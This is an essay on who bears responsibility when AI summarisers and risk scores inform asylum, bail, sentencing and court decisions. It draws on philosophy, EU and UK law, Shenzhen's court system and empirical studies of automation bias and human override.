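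His lawyer would also struggle to get an explanation from the person who signed the letter. Buddeberg points out that if nobody can understand how a system reached a result, a human intermediary can't justify it and can at best explain why people used the system. The caseworker doesn't know why the model ignored page 31. The supplier can say that it was probably because the instructions asked about persecution and the man mentioned torture while talking about doctors. Only the minister can say why he thought the time saved was worth the risk. The man shouldn't have to collect these answers himself, so the ministry needs someone whose job is to do it for him.

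### Four kinds of gap

The case also shows that a single term is too broad to describe what can go wrong. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that people use "responsibility gap" for at least four connected problems, some of which also arise with machines that don't learn.

Their *culpability gap* is the one Matthias had in mind, where something bad happens and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. That gap hardly arises when the trade unionist's asylum claim is refused, but a *moral accountability gap* does, where people can no longer explain their own conduct to each other. The example they give is a doctor who can't tell a patient the reasons for her diagnosis, and the caseworker is in much the same position.

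A *public accountability gap* exists when citizens can't get an explanation for what a public body has done, often because technical experts or private companies made the real choices. The supplier's 400-word limit was one such choice. It determined how much of a claimant's story an officer would see first, but no minister announced it and no member of Parliament could question it. Finally, an *active responsibility gap* exists when people don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or don't feel motivated to fulfil it. The supplier's engineers may have cared a great deal about accuracy but never thought of an omission as an error.

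Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against expecting a single technical or legal fix to close all four gaps. They are right in the trade unionist's case. References to the transcript would have helped the caseworker find page 31 if she had had time to look. Compensation would have helped him afterwards, but he still wouldn't have learned what went wrong, and the supplier's tests would have stayed the same.

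They give several reasons to worry when nobody is to blame. People who can always excuse themselves have less incentive to be careful, victims are less likely to get compensation, and their anger has no proper target. In 2016 the legal philosopher John Danaher named a related problem the *retribution gap*. People who have suffered a serious wrong usually want to see someone punished who deserves it. If a robot did the harm, there may be no such person, but people will still want to punish someone. Danaher feared that they would look for a scapegoat. Opponents of retribution may reply that people should learn to live without it. That would be admirable, but a minister under pressure from the press is more likely to dismiss a caseworker than to try to change how the public thinks about punishment.

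### Is there any reason to welcome a gap?

Mainz and colleagues argue that there is. They imagine a government that must decide who qualifies for financial aid and can use either officials or a computer. Both would make the same number and kinds of mistakes, so the same number of people would be wrongly denied money. But if officials decide, some of them will also be responsible for wronging those people. Mainz and colleagues think this is bad for the officials, and not only because it may lead to blame or a guilty conscience.

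Mainz and colleagues support this with a story about a parent whose daughter, Anna, is on the way to hospital after a fight with another girl. One girl attacked and the other defended herself, and both have the same injuries. The parent doesn't know which girl was the attacker. Most parents would hope it wasn't Anna, and Mainz and colleagues think they would still have reason to hope so if the camera footage was ruined, neither girl could remember the fight, and nobody would ever find out. If so, being responsible for a wrong makes a person's life worse even when it has no further consequences. A government can spare its officials this harm by letting a computer decide.

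They claim only that this is one reason in favour of the computer, and that other reasons may outweigh it. The reason has some force in asylum cases. An officer may never get over learning that a man she refused was later killed, and her suffering does not help him.

Sparing officers from doing wrong doesn't count for much against the claimant's interests. Suppose officers and a computer each wrongly refuse 60 people out of every 1,000. Using the computer spares the officers 60 wrongs. But if having to answer for their decisions makes officers slightly more careful, and this saves even one of the 60 from torture, that surely matters more than sparing officers the other 59 wrongs. An asylum office also couldn't confirm that the two were equally accurate, because it seldom learns which refusals were wrong.

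The computer might not reduce wrongdoing. Mainz and colleagues accept that a government which introduces such a system seems at least partly responsible for what the system does, and they assume only for the sake of argument that a responsibility gap remains. Without that assumption, the minister who chose the computer could be responsible for all 60 wrongs. If the aim is to spare officers the burden of having wronged people, giving them 25 more minutes per claim would do that and also help the claimants.

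### The moral crumple zone

People don't always blame whoever had the most control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" by analogy with a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that when an automated system fails, the human operator nearest to it may absorb the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

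One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open and was letting out cooling water. The indicator light in the control room showed only whether the valve had received power to open, not whether it was open. When the light went out, the operators thought the valve had closed. They made serious mistakes over the next hours, partly because of a misleading light that somebody else had designed.

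The caseworker who refused the trade unionist could easily end up in the same position. Her ministry could announce that a trained official had made the decision and had failed to follow the rules on reading transcripts. Both statements would be true, but a newspaper that printed them would leave its readers thinking the tool had played no part. Whether this would be unfair depends on how much control she had. An officer who has time to read the file but doesn't is at fault rather than a crumple zone.

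Overseers seem to feel less responsible when a machine leaves them no choice. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to monitor a simulated delivery drone. They watched ten short videos in which the drone got into trouble, for example because of bad weather, and had seven seconds each time to choose what it should do. The screen showed six actions, and an AI system had blocked none, two, four or five of them as unsafe, depending on the group. In the last video every action led to a crash, so everyone had at least one failure to think about. Participants then rated how responsible they and others were.

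People who could only accept or reject a single action felt much less responsible than people with more choices, and they rejected it only about 3 percent of the time. Having two, four or six actions to choose from made no significant difference. Ratings of the developer's responsibility didn't differ significantly between the groups, and ratings of the AI's responsibility differed much less than people's ratings of their own. Participants held the AI about as responsible as its developer, although most philosophers would say that an AI can't be responsible at all.

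The support also improved decisions only in the group that had a single action left. In this experiment, the restriction that made the drone safer also made its overseers feel less responsible. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options as long as a meaningful choice remains, but they worry that some will offer only the appearance of one. This worry seems justified, since people with two options felt as responsible as people with six.

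An asylum officer always has at least two options, to grant or refuse, so she may feel fully responsible for a refusal even if a bad summary hid the only good reason to grant the claim. The experiment can't confirm this, because its participants were not professionals, nobody was in danger, and the AI restricted their choices rather than their information. It also measured how people judged themselves, while Elish is concerned with how others judge them. A public looking for someone to punish may not be lenient just because an officer felt she had no choice.

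### Only judges are responsible in Shenzhen

Courts in the Chinese city of Shenzhen have a much simpler rule about who is responsible for the machine. Since June 2024 they have used a system based on a large language model in more than 600,000 cases, according to the business news outlet 第一财经 (Yicai), in *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026). Judges first used the system for civil and commercial cases, and can now use it for criminal and administrative ones too. China's Supreme People's Court has built its functions into a national platform, which 23 courts are trying out before a wider launch.

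The system mainly drafts the reasoning in a judgment. The judge first reaches a preliminary decision, the model writes reasons for it, and the judge revises them. Under the Supreme People's Court's rules, AI may never decide a case in a judge's place, however advanced it becomes, and only judges bear judicial responsibility. They remain responsible for the quality of their cases for life. Zhuang Liu, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong who interviewed about twenty of the judges and developers, expects this rule to remain even if models learn to weigh complicated evidence on their own.

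The rule has the great advantage that a losing party knows whom to complain about. It is also fair for drafting, because a judge who has already decided can recognise reasons that aren't hers and cross them out. Liu has one worry about drafting, which he and his colleagues call the "echo" of bias. A judge who writes her own reasons may discover that they don't support her decision. If a model supplies well-organised arguments for whatever she decided first, she may never find out, and a better model would make this more likely. Liu stresses that there isn't yet enough evidence to confirm this effect.

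The rule is harder to defend for what the system does earlier in the case, when it summarises the facts from the parties' documents, lists the points in dispute and suggests questions for the hearing. If it leaves out something important, the judge will make her preliminary decision without that information, much as the caseworker did. Making her alone responsible could turn her into a moral crumple zone. Eleven judges worked full time with the company that built the system, so some people in the courts understand it, but a judge who signs a judgment drafted with its help may not be one of them. The rule also doesn't settle what the company or the court's managers should be responsible for.

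American lawyers also hold the human judge responsible. Browning (2025), in *The Dawn of the “AI Judge”?*, writes that responsibility will always remain with the "flesh-and-blood judge". This principle does not settle what happens when a litigant goes to court.

### The judge who kept her immunity

T. Matthew Phillips, a lawyer representing himself, sued the judge in his Nevada divorce case because he believed she had let AI decide it. According to Yona's *No Can Sue*, Judge Mari Parlade had rejected five of his motions in a single document, calling them frivolous because they lacked a heading that the local rules required. Phillips said the motions did have the heading, but not in capital letters. He concluded that a machine had searched for the capitals and that the judge had never looked at the result.

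Judges in the United States generally have absolute immunity from claims for damages over their rulings, even if they acted maliciously. There are exceptions for acts that aren't judicial and for cases where a judge clearly had no jurisdiction at all. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, Phillips alleged that a judge, Parlade, had relied wholly on AI in an order. He argued that both exceptions applied, because a judge who hands over the whole decision hasn't performed a judicial act. A federal judge, Gloria Navarro, dismissed his claim on 12 August 2026. Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order Is Covered by Judicial* (2026), a post by the law professor Eugene Volokh, quotes her reasoning. Navarro found that the act was judicial however Parlade had reached the result, because issuing a ruling is a normal function of a judge, the dispute was about a case before Parlade, and nobody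 claimed that the events had happened outside Parlade's chambers.

The court never determined whether Parlade had used AI. Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made*, adds that no fact in the decision supports the allegation. A person can also miss a heading when rushed, or insist on capitals.

The ruling concerns only legal liability and does not give judges permission to delegate their decisions. Volokh notes that a litigant can still raise the same complaint on appeal or in disciplinary proceedings. Immunity also serves a purpose unrelated to computers, since judges could hardly work if everyone who lost a case could sue them. Still, the result is almost the reverse of what Matthias feared, which was that the law would find nobody responsible for what a machine decided. The court treated the decision as entirely the judge's own,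 even assuming she had contributed nothing to it, and then protected her from liability.

Appeals and public embarrassment have worked better than lawsuits in some recent cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025) reports that judges in New Jersey and Mississippi withdrew opinions containing citations that AI had made up. An intern had used the software in one court and a law clerk in the other, but the judges had to explain themselves after the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee wrote to them. In Georgia, an appeals court overturned a divorce decree that relied on fake cases, according to ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI*. In the same article, Scott Schlegel, an appeals judge in Louisiana, says such mistakes are worse than those of lawyers, who can be punished for them, because "when judges do it,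 it becomes the law."

Litigants could spot the errors in the two withdrawn opinions because anyone can look up a citation and see that the case doesn't exist. The trade unionist's summary left out the burns but contained no false statement that someone could check. His lawyer found the burns only because she read as far as page 31.

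## Does a human final say solve the problem?

The trade unionist's lawyer won his appeal by reading the transcript, which the caseworker had signed off without reading. Governments that use computers in serious decisions nearly always promise that a person will check the result, and several laws now require it. The check protects people only if reviewers catch more of the machine's mistakes than they introduce. That seems to depend a great deal on what the machine gives them.

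### When is a decision "solely" automated?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. National law can make exceptions if it also protects the people concerned, and a company can rely on a contract or explicit consent. In those last two cases, the person can demand a human review, give her own side and contest the result. A separate directive sets a similar rule for the police and criminal justice.

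A ministry could exploit the word "solely" by paying someone to click "confirm" under each computed refusal and then denying that a computer had decided anything. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a subtler version of this argument in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA computes how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A woman whose loan application had failed asked how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough outline of the method but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision.

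According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan almost every time SCHUFA's credit score was too low. The European judges held that computing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA could say it had made no decision, and the lender couldn't explain a calculation it hadn't made. The test is therefore how far the score determines the outcome, even when a person formally makes the final decision. This is roughly the line between delegation and decision support. The ruling leaves open how much reliance is too much.

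Britain has loosened its version of the rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 in British law and treats a decision as solely automated only if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Organisations may fully automate most decisions that significantly affect people, provided they inform those people and let them respond, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as a person's religion, ethnicity or political opinions. Most asylum claims depend on such facts, so a wholly automated refusal would still need a special justification.

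A caseworker who writes an asylum refusal herself after reading a machine's summary, but not the interview transcript, is clearly involved in the decision, though it is harder to say whether her involvement is meaningful. Ministers may define meaningful involvement further by regulation. A definition that mentioned the interview record would help claimants more than one that mentioned only the official's authority.

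### The EU AI Act counts the purpose, not the reviewer

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, instead lists uses that it treats as high-risk. These include helping an authority examine asylum applications, assessing whether a person will reoffend, and helping a court research the facts and the law or apply the law to a case. High-risk systems are legal, but their makers and users must meet requirements such as accuracy and human oversight.

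A system stays on the high-risk list even if a person reviews its output. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that human involvement can't change what a system is for. This closes a gap in the privacy rules, where Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a person's involvement can take a decision outside it.

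The law firm Cuatrecasas lists four exemptions, for software that performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, detects patterns in decisions without replacing human assessment, or does preparatory work for an assessment. None applies to a system that profiles people. A ministry might well argue that summarising an interview is preparatory work, and the Act's preamble gives this some support by citing text processing and translation as examples of such work. But the European Commission's draft guidelines restrict the exemption to functions whose outputs don't materially influence the examination of an individual case. A summary that an officer reads before deciding whether to believe someone seems unlikely to qualify, though the guidelines aren't final and the ministry's argument could still succeed.

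*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the amended law, requires makers to design a high-risk system so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other information should have changed the decision. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, two competent people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive the requirement for a second person in asylum and border control if they consider it disproportionate.

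These duties don't bind asylum offices or courts yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law from July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their makers significantly change the design, but public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. An asylum office that introduces a summariser in January 2027 could therefore use it for three and a half years before the oversight duty applied.

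### India would ban the score and allow the summary

The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026), released in June as a draft for public comment, are stricter. They would forbid courts to use AI risk scores for any purpose, including bail, the risk of reoffending and the credibility of witnesses, and no authority could relax the ban. It is unclear whether the ban would cover a tool like the PSA, because the draft defines AI as a system that infers and learns, while the PSA only adds up fixed points.

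The same draft allows software to summarise documents, with prior approval and under supervision. Users must take reasonable care to verify its output, but the responsible officer may skip verification if he records his reasons in writing. He alone is responsible for the decision and can't use the system's opacity as an excuse. In mid-June the court extended the public comment period (*Extension of time for submission of views/comments*, 2026). The Hindi-language newspaper Jagran still described the rules as a draft in late November.

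There are respectable reasons to ban risk scores, such as the objection to jailing a man for what people like him tend to do. The worry that judges will obey the scores is a weaker reason, because the evidence suggests that they don't.

### Judges who had the score did about the same as judges who didn't

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first randomised field trial of a risk score in court, which Ben-Michael, Imai and their colleagues analysed. The judge received the PSA's assessment of the defendant in a randomly chosen subset of the 1,891 cases and decided without it in the rest. The judge could release the defendant on their signature or set a small or large cash bail.

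Judges who had the PSA followed its recommendation about 70 percent of the time. Yet their rates of false positives and false negatives for reoffending didn't differ significantly from those of judges without it. The result was the same for men and women and across racial groups.

A judge and a tool could agree in 70 percent of cases even if the judge ignored the tool. Suppose a judge who has never seen a score demands cash bail in 25 percent of cases, the tool recommends it in 20 percent, and there is no connection between the cases they pick. Both will favour release on a signature in 0.75 × 0.80, or 60 percent, of cases and cash bail in 0.25 × 0.20, or 5 percent, so they will agree 65 percent of the time. Researchers need the comparison group to measure influence, and in this trial they found very little.

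The trial makes it very unlikely that the tool transformed bail decisions, but it does not rule out a small benefit or harm. If the two groups were about equal in size and the outcome occurred in nearly 30 percent of cases, chance alone could produce a gap of about four percentage points. Judges may also have been sensible to ignore the tool here, since the PSA's recommendations contained more errors than the decisions of unaided judges.

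Laboratory studies in the same review found modest effects too. In one, people who saw algorithmic advice changed their prediction in 7 percent of cases. In another, advice made people's predictions more accurate, but they would have done even better by copying the algorithm every time.

The most favourable figures come from a pooled analysis of 22 observational studies, which found that the odds of incarceration fell to 0.63 of their previous level where courts used risk tools. If half of all defendants would otherwise have gone to jail, about 39 percent would go with the tools in use. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the reduction small, though eleven fewer people in every hundred does not seem small. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the team that pooled them rated the evidence as weak.

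### Virginia's judges lost interest

Virginia's judges have had a sentencing score since 2003. Stevenson and Doleac found that the judges frequently departed from its advice and that its influence on their sentences declined over the years. Critics of such tools often fear the opposite, that judges will rely on them more heavily as the novelty wears off.

An offender's age, marital status, employment and race all helped predict when judges departed from the tool's advice. The first three were associated with more lenient sentences than the tool advised. Black offenders tended to receive longer sentences, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think may reflect the judges' own bias.

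A judge who is lenient with a young man may be allowing for his lesser blame, which the score doesn't measure. Judges have no such defence for giving a Black offender a longer sentence than a white offender with the same score. Virginia's judges used their discretion to do both, and a rule that guarantees judges the final say protects both practices.

### A few judges override well

Overriding an algorithm's score is useful when the judge knows something relevant that the score leaves out. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tested how often this happens in bail cases, using the random assignment of cases to 62 judges. In their 2023 working paper, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm.

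To find out what the better judges were doing, the team collected details from case reports that the algorithm hadn't used. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, these judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or who were charged with violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, although such an address did little to predict misconduct. It looks like a warning sign, and judges who jail these defendants never learn whether they would have returned to court.

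Ten percent of 62 judges is about six people, too few to support a theory of good judging. But the finding suggests that it is a mistake to ask whether human review helps in general, because the same right to override improved decisions in some courtrooms and made them worse in others.

### Why pilots trust the machine and judges don't

Research on automation bias, which began mainly in aviation, gives reason to doubt that a human final say is enough. In a 1999 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor a simulated cockpit. Some of them had a very reliable computer that watched the gauges and announced important events. These students missed about four in ten of the events the computer failed to announce, while students without it caught nearly all of them. Many of the students with the computer also followed a wrong instruction from it, even though gauges they knew to be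 accurate contradicted it.

Psychologists call the missed events errors of omission and the wrongly obeyed instructions errors of commission. Judges with a risk score seem to make few errors of commission. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence doesn't suggest over-reliance and should calm lawyers' fears. That is a fair reading for the few American tools that researchers have studied, but a judge who rejects 30 percent of the recommendations may be rejecting the wrong ones.

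The two bodies of research conflict less than they seem to. In the cockpit, the computer took over the monitoring, and people stopped looking at the gauges. A risk score doesn't take over any part of a judge's work. She still has the file, the lawyers' arguments and the defendant in front of her, and often a view of her own before she sees the score. She also has aims that the score doesn't reflect. Officials who lack these things behave more like the students. Swiss placement officers, who normally don't meet the refugees they place, followed 97 percent of the recommendations in the GeoMatch trial.

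If this explanation is right, knowing the case protects people from automation bias more than professional pride and experience do. The same official might resist a score but accept a summary too readily.

### A score adds to the file, while a summary can replace it

A judge and an asylum officer can both "disregard" a computer's output, in the language of Article 14, but doing so takes the officer more work. If the judge distrusts a risk score, she can ignore it and rely on the information she already had, without extra work. An officer who distrusts a summary has to read the transcript, which may take more than an hour.

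A reviewer is also more likely to notice a wrong score than an omission from a summary. If a middle-aged man with no criminal record gets a score of 6 out of 6, the judge will see at once that something is wrong. The trade unionist's summary left out his burned feet, but nothing in it looked wrong, because a short detention was consistent with his not having seen a doctor. The caseworker could have overruled a recommendation to refuse him, but she was given none, and she couldn't correct an omission she didn't know about. She was in the same position as the students whose computer had stayed silent.

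The PSA trial is no reason to trust summaries. The judges' independence in that trial came from the file, and a summary may take the file's place. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi leave document summarisation out of their review. The closest thing to a trial in asylum work is the Home Office's small pilot, which tested only summaries that specialists had already approved.

The distinction depends on how people use the tools, so it isn't perfectly sharp. A tired judge may stop reading once she has seen a high score. An officer may read every page of the transcript after the summary, using the summary only as a guide. Even then, the summary may affect how she reads. If it has led her to believe that the soldiers released the man unharmed, she may skim a page that seems to be about doctors. This is a plausible guess about asylum officers that researchers could test.

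Officials have always relied on other people's summaries, such as clerks' memos and probation officers' reports, and those leave things out too. But a defendant usually sees the probation report before sentencing, as Loomis did, and can tell the court what is missing. A judge can also ask her clerk whether the man ever explained why he didn't see a doctor. An officer could ask a language model the same question, and it might find page 31 in seconds, but she would first have to suspect that the summary had left something out.

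In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) argues more generally that a reviewer at the end of the process may achieve little, because people often make the important judgements earlier, when they choose a system's goals and constraints. He calls holding people to account only for the visible results the "oversight fallacy". He is mainly concerned with systems that pursue goals continuously, such as one that manages a city's traffic and policing. He thinks a human reviewer was good enough for older tools that flagged risks or summarised case files, because an official still visibly made the decision.

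Santoro is too generous to the summaries, as the 400-word limit on the trade unionist's story shows. His proposed remedy, to set limits on a system before anyone uses it, would work well here. A ministry could have required by contract that no summary omit an account of violence.

### What checking costs

A summary saves time because officers read less of the transcript, but this also makes them miss what the summary leaves out. Suppose a transcript takes 70 minutes to read and its summary takes 5. Suppose also that in 100 of every 1,000 cases, the summary leaves out one important passage, which is equally likely to be anywhere in the transcript. An officer who reads the summary and then part of the transcript will find the missing passage only if it is in the part she reads.

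| Share of transcript read | Minutes per case | Minutes saved | Omissions caught | Omissions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 65 | 0 | 100 |
| Half | 40 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Three quarters | 57.5 | 12.5 | 75 | 25 |
| Nine tenths | 68 | 2 | 90 | 10 |
| All | 75 | −5 | 100 | 0 |

In the table, an officer who checks everything takes longer with the summary than without it. The real trade-off is probably less severe, because a summary can speed up the reading. But a ministry still can't deliver both the full time saving in the top row and the full check in the bottom row.

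Officers could use the same time better. In the second row, an officer reads half of every transcript, saves 30 minutes a case and misses half of the omissions. Suppose instead that she grants claims on the summary alone but reads the whole transcript before any refusal. If she leans towards refusing half of the claims after reading the summaries, she spends 75 minutes on each of those and 5 on each of the others. The average is still 40 minutes a case, but no omission can contribute to a refusal.

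This arrangement would have saved the trade unionist ten months. But it could also lead to wrongful grants, because an omitted passage can count against a claimant. A man might mention on page 40 that he once guarded prisoners for a militia that tortured them, which could exclude him from refugee status, and the officer would grant his claim without knowing this. Anyone who thinks a wrongful refusal is much worse than a wrongful grant should accept this risk more readily than the one in the second row.

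### What a reviewer needs

The first requirement is access to the record itself, in a form that is practical to check. The trade unionist's caseworker had the transcript, but the summary had no page references to help her find the relevant passages.

She also lacked time. Article 14 covers the design of the system and what its overseers must be able to understand and do, but it sets no minimum time for a case. Awareness of automation bias might make an officer want to read as far as page 31, but it wouldn't give her the time. A ministry that took its own rule seriously would work out how long the reading takes before setting the daily target.

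Officials need practical as well as legal authority to disagree with a computer. The AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A caseworker may have all three on paper but know that her manager counts decisions, not corrections. If setting a summary aside takes half a morning and makes her miss her monthly target, she has little practical authority to do it. India's draft gets the incentives backwards in one respect. An officer who skips verification must write down why, which takes a minute, but verifying may take an hour. Recording reasons would do more good if someone read them and rejected the bad ones.

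Finally, reviewers have to learn about their errors, or they can't know how carefully to check. Bail judges could in principle find out what happened after they overrode a score and released someone. Asylum officers rarely learn what followed their decisions, because of selective labels and because returned claimants are not heard from. But officers can compare a summary with the transcript the same afternoon and see whether it left something out, without knowing what happens after a refusal.

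A ministry could test its reviewers. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares ways of checking whether human oversight meets the law, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether it works. A checklist would record whether the caseworker had access to the transcript and had taken a training course. For an experiment, the ministry might take 200 closed cases, delete one important fact from the summary in 40 of them, and count how many of these omissions caseworkers notice while working to their normal daily target. If they noticed 35, the minister would have good grounds to tell Parliament that human review works, but if they noticed only eight, he would know that reviewers miss most such omissions.

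The numbers are invented. The experiment would cost little compared with a single year of appeals, and it would put no claimant at risk because the cases are closed. Officers who knew they were being tested might read more carefully than usual, so the ministry should mix the altered files with ordinary training work and repeat the test from time to time.

### When overriding makes things worse

Even improved human review may not be good enough to justify letting people overrule the machine. Moor rejects the rule that computers should never make decisions that people can't override. He gives the example of a self-driving car whose accident rate soars whenever a passenger takes over. The bail judges in Angelova's study seem similar to those passengers, since nine in ten of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

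A court might want to forbid overrides in bail cases, but it would first have to be sure that its tool does better without them. Moor's example includes a known accident rate both with and without human intervention. In the randomised trial, the PSA made more errors than the judges, so forbidding overrides there would probably have made decisions worse. Even with a better algorithm, a ban would stop the best judges from acting on what they notice. A court could start with milder measures, such as asking for a written reason for each override and later telling the judge how the released defendants behaved. If a judge's overrides still did no better than chance after some years, the case for limiting them would be much stronger.

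Moor's argument is much weaker for sentencing, where nobody can count wrong decisions the way they can count accidents. A judge in Virginia who gave a young thief less time than the tool advised may have slightly increased the risk of another theft, but this doesn't show that she was wrong. Researchers can show that some departures from the tool's advice are indefensible, such as those that vary with the defendant's race, but they can't tally the rest to determine whether the judges or the tool had the better record.

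For asylum summaries, the analogy fails at an earlier step. An officer who puts the summary aside and reads the transcript sees all the evidence instead of a shorter version, whereas a passenger who grabs the wheel replaces the computer's judgement with his own. The officer may still misjudge the claimant, and others will wait longer while she reads, but it is hard to see how knowing about the burned feet would make her decision worse.

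Moor also thinks people remain responsible after a computer has proved itself. In his view, they must keep asking what it is competent to do, how anyone has shown this, and why it is better to use it than a person in the particular situation. Passengers who can't take the wheel of a self-driving car can still demand the accident figures and vote to take the cars off the road. Moor feared that economic pressure would stop people from asking. An asylum office faces that kind of pressure when tens of thousands of people are waiting and a tool is expected to save an hour on each case.

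## Should a human judge even if a machine would judge better?

Many objections to computer judges would disappear if a machine made fewer mistakes than any judge or asylum officer, treated like cases alike, and gave sound reasons that were also its real ones. Such a machine would be hard to recognise, since no outcome shows that a sentence was deserved and asylum offices seldom learn whom they wrongly refused. Imagining one is still useful because it separates people who object only to bad machines from people who would object to any machine.

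Joseph Weizenbaum would have objected to a machine judge even if it judged better than a human. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and he was dismayed when people confided in it. In a 1976 passage that Moor quotes, he conceded that computers can make judicial decisions and may sometimes get them right, but he thought people shouldn't give them the task because they would always decide on "bases no human being should be willing to accept". He regarded computers as outsiders to human affairs, much as a traveller is an outsider to a foreign culture.

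Moor replied that Weizenbaum had confused a lack of information with a lack of competence, and that an informed outsider can be competent. A visiting doctor may treat a local disease better than anyone who grew up in the area, and a computer that never gets an infection may still select the right antibiotic. Moor also objected that Weizenbaum never explained whether "bases" meant a computer's internal workings or the justifications it could offer. If he meant the justifications, people can read them and judge whether they are acceptable.

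Moor wins the argument about competence, but Weizenbaum had already granted that the computer might be right, so their dispute depends on whether a judgment is more like a cure or an apology. A patient wants to get well and hardly cares who or what chose the antibiotic. But if a man has a program write and send his apology and never reads it, his wife has not received a better apology than the clumsy one he would have written.

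### Can a computer blame anyone?

A fine and a tax can cost a driver the same amount, but the fine also tells her that she did something wrong. The philosopher Antony Duff built a theory of punishment on this difference. In his view, a sentence should communicate to the offender the censure that his crime deserves, in the hope that he will understand it, repent and make amends. It treats him as someone who can follow reasons and answer back. Duff's theory isn't about computers, but it yields an argument against computer judges if one adds a premise about who can censure:

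1. A criminal sentence should censure the offender for what he did.
2. Only a moral agent, who understands wrongdoing and can answer for its own, can censure anyone.
3. A computer is not a moral agent.
4. Therefore, a computer can't sentence an offender as he should be sentenced, however well it chooses the number of years.

The second premise is plausible. When a boy lights a cigarette in his bedroom and sets off the smoke alarm, his mother will blame him, but the alarm doesn't. If the alarm played a recording of someone telling him to be ashamed, the reproach would come from the person who recorded it.

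The recording also suggests an objection, because a judge doesn't censure offenders on her own behalf either. She speaks for the state. English law requires a life sentence for murder, and the judge chooses only the minimum term the murderer must serve before he can apply for parole. The life sentence still censures him, even though Parliament fixed it without knowing he existed. If Parliament can censure a murderer through a statute, perhaps it can censure a car thief through a computer it has authorised.

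This works for penalties that are the same for everyone who commits the offence, such as a speeding fine. It works less well for the eighteen months that the car thief received. His sentence expresses a view about how much blame he deserves, given his youth and his record. If a computer alone has considered these things, nobody in the state holds that view. A judge could solve the problem by reading the computer's reasons, agreeing with them and pronouncing the sentence as her own, so the argument still allows a computer to draft almost everything.

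Under that solution, the judge's agreement matters only if she is free to disagree, and a judge who is free to disagree will sometimes replace the machine's sentence with a worse one. Anyone who accepts the argument has to decide how many worse sentences they would tolerate for the sake of real censure. Some may be acceptable for murder, but few people would accept any for a parking offence.

The argument hardly applies to asylum. According to the United Nations refugee agency's handbook, recognition declares that someone is already a refugee rather than making him one, and that declaration doesn't blame anyone present. The legal scholar Matthew Price has argued that granting asylum condemns the government that persecuted the claimant, but a foreign minister can condemn that government separately in a speech. A refusal comes closer to censure when the office accuses the claimant of lying,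 and a person who accuses someone of lying ought to believe it. But an office can refuse a claim for lack of evidence without making that accusation.

### Bearing the weight of a decision

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, makes an argument that doesn't depend on punishment. She thinks that a machine's decision can be an injustice in itself, even if human experts agree that it is correct. Her reasoning runs roughly as follows:

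1. When someone's life or liberty is at stake, the person is owed recognition respect, which is the respect due to people simply as human moral agents.
2. Showing this respect requires a decision-maker who sees the person's particular situation and takes responsibility for the decision, knowing what it will do to that person's life.
3. A computer can't do this, because it has no self-awareness and doesn't share people's vulnerability.
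4. Therefore, a computer's decision denies people something they are owed, even when it is right.

Susienka thinks that a life-changing decision about another person should affect the person making it emotionally, and that someone who merely reports a computer's output hasn't taken on the weight of the decision. This worry applies even if nothing goes wrong, unlike Matthias's responsibility gap, which arises when something goes wrong and nobody is to blame.

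She also sees a loss for the people who stop deciding. A judge who has to apply a harsh law to one teenager after another has a reason to ask whether the law is right. If a computer applied it, the same number of teenagers would go to prison, but fewer people with influence would have to look at them. This part of her argument is about consequences, so it could turn out to be false, for example if journalists and prison visitors questioned the law instead.

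Many human hearings don't come close to her ideal. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, points out that appearing before an official who ranks people quickly can itself be an indignity. A powerful stranger, who may simply dislike the person, discusses their failings, often in public. Huq suggests that an impersonal machine might sometimes protect dignity better, and mentions users of a therapy chatbot who found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. The caseworker who refused the trade unionist didn't have time to read his whole transcript, so she can't have seen much of his particular situation.

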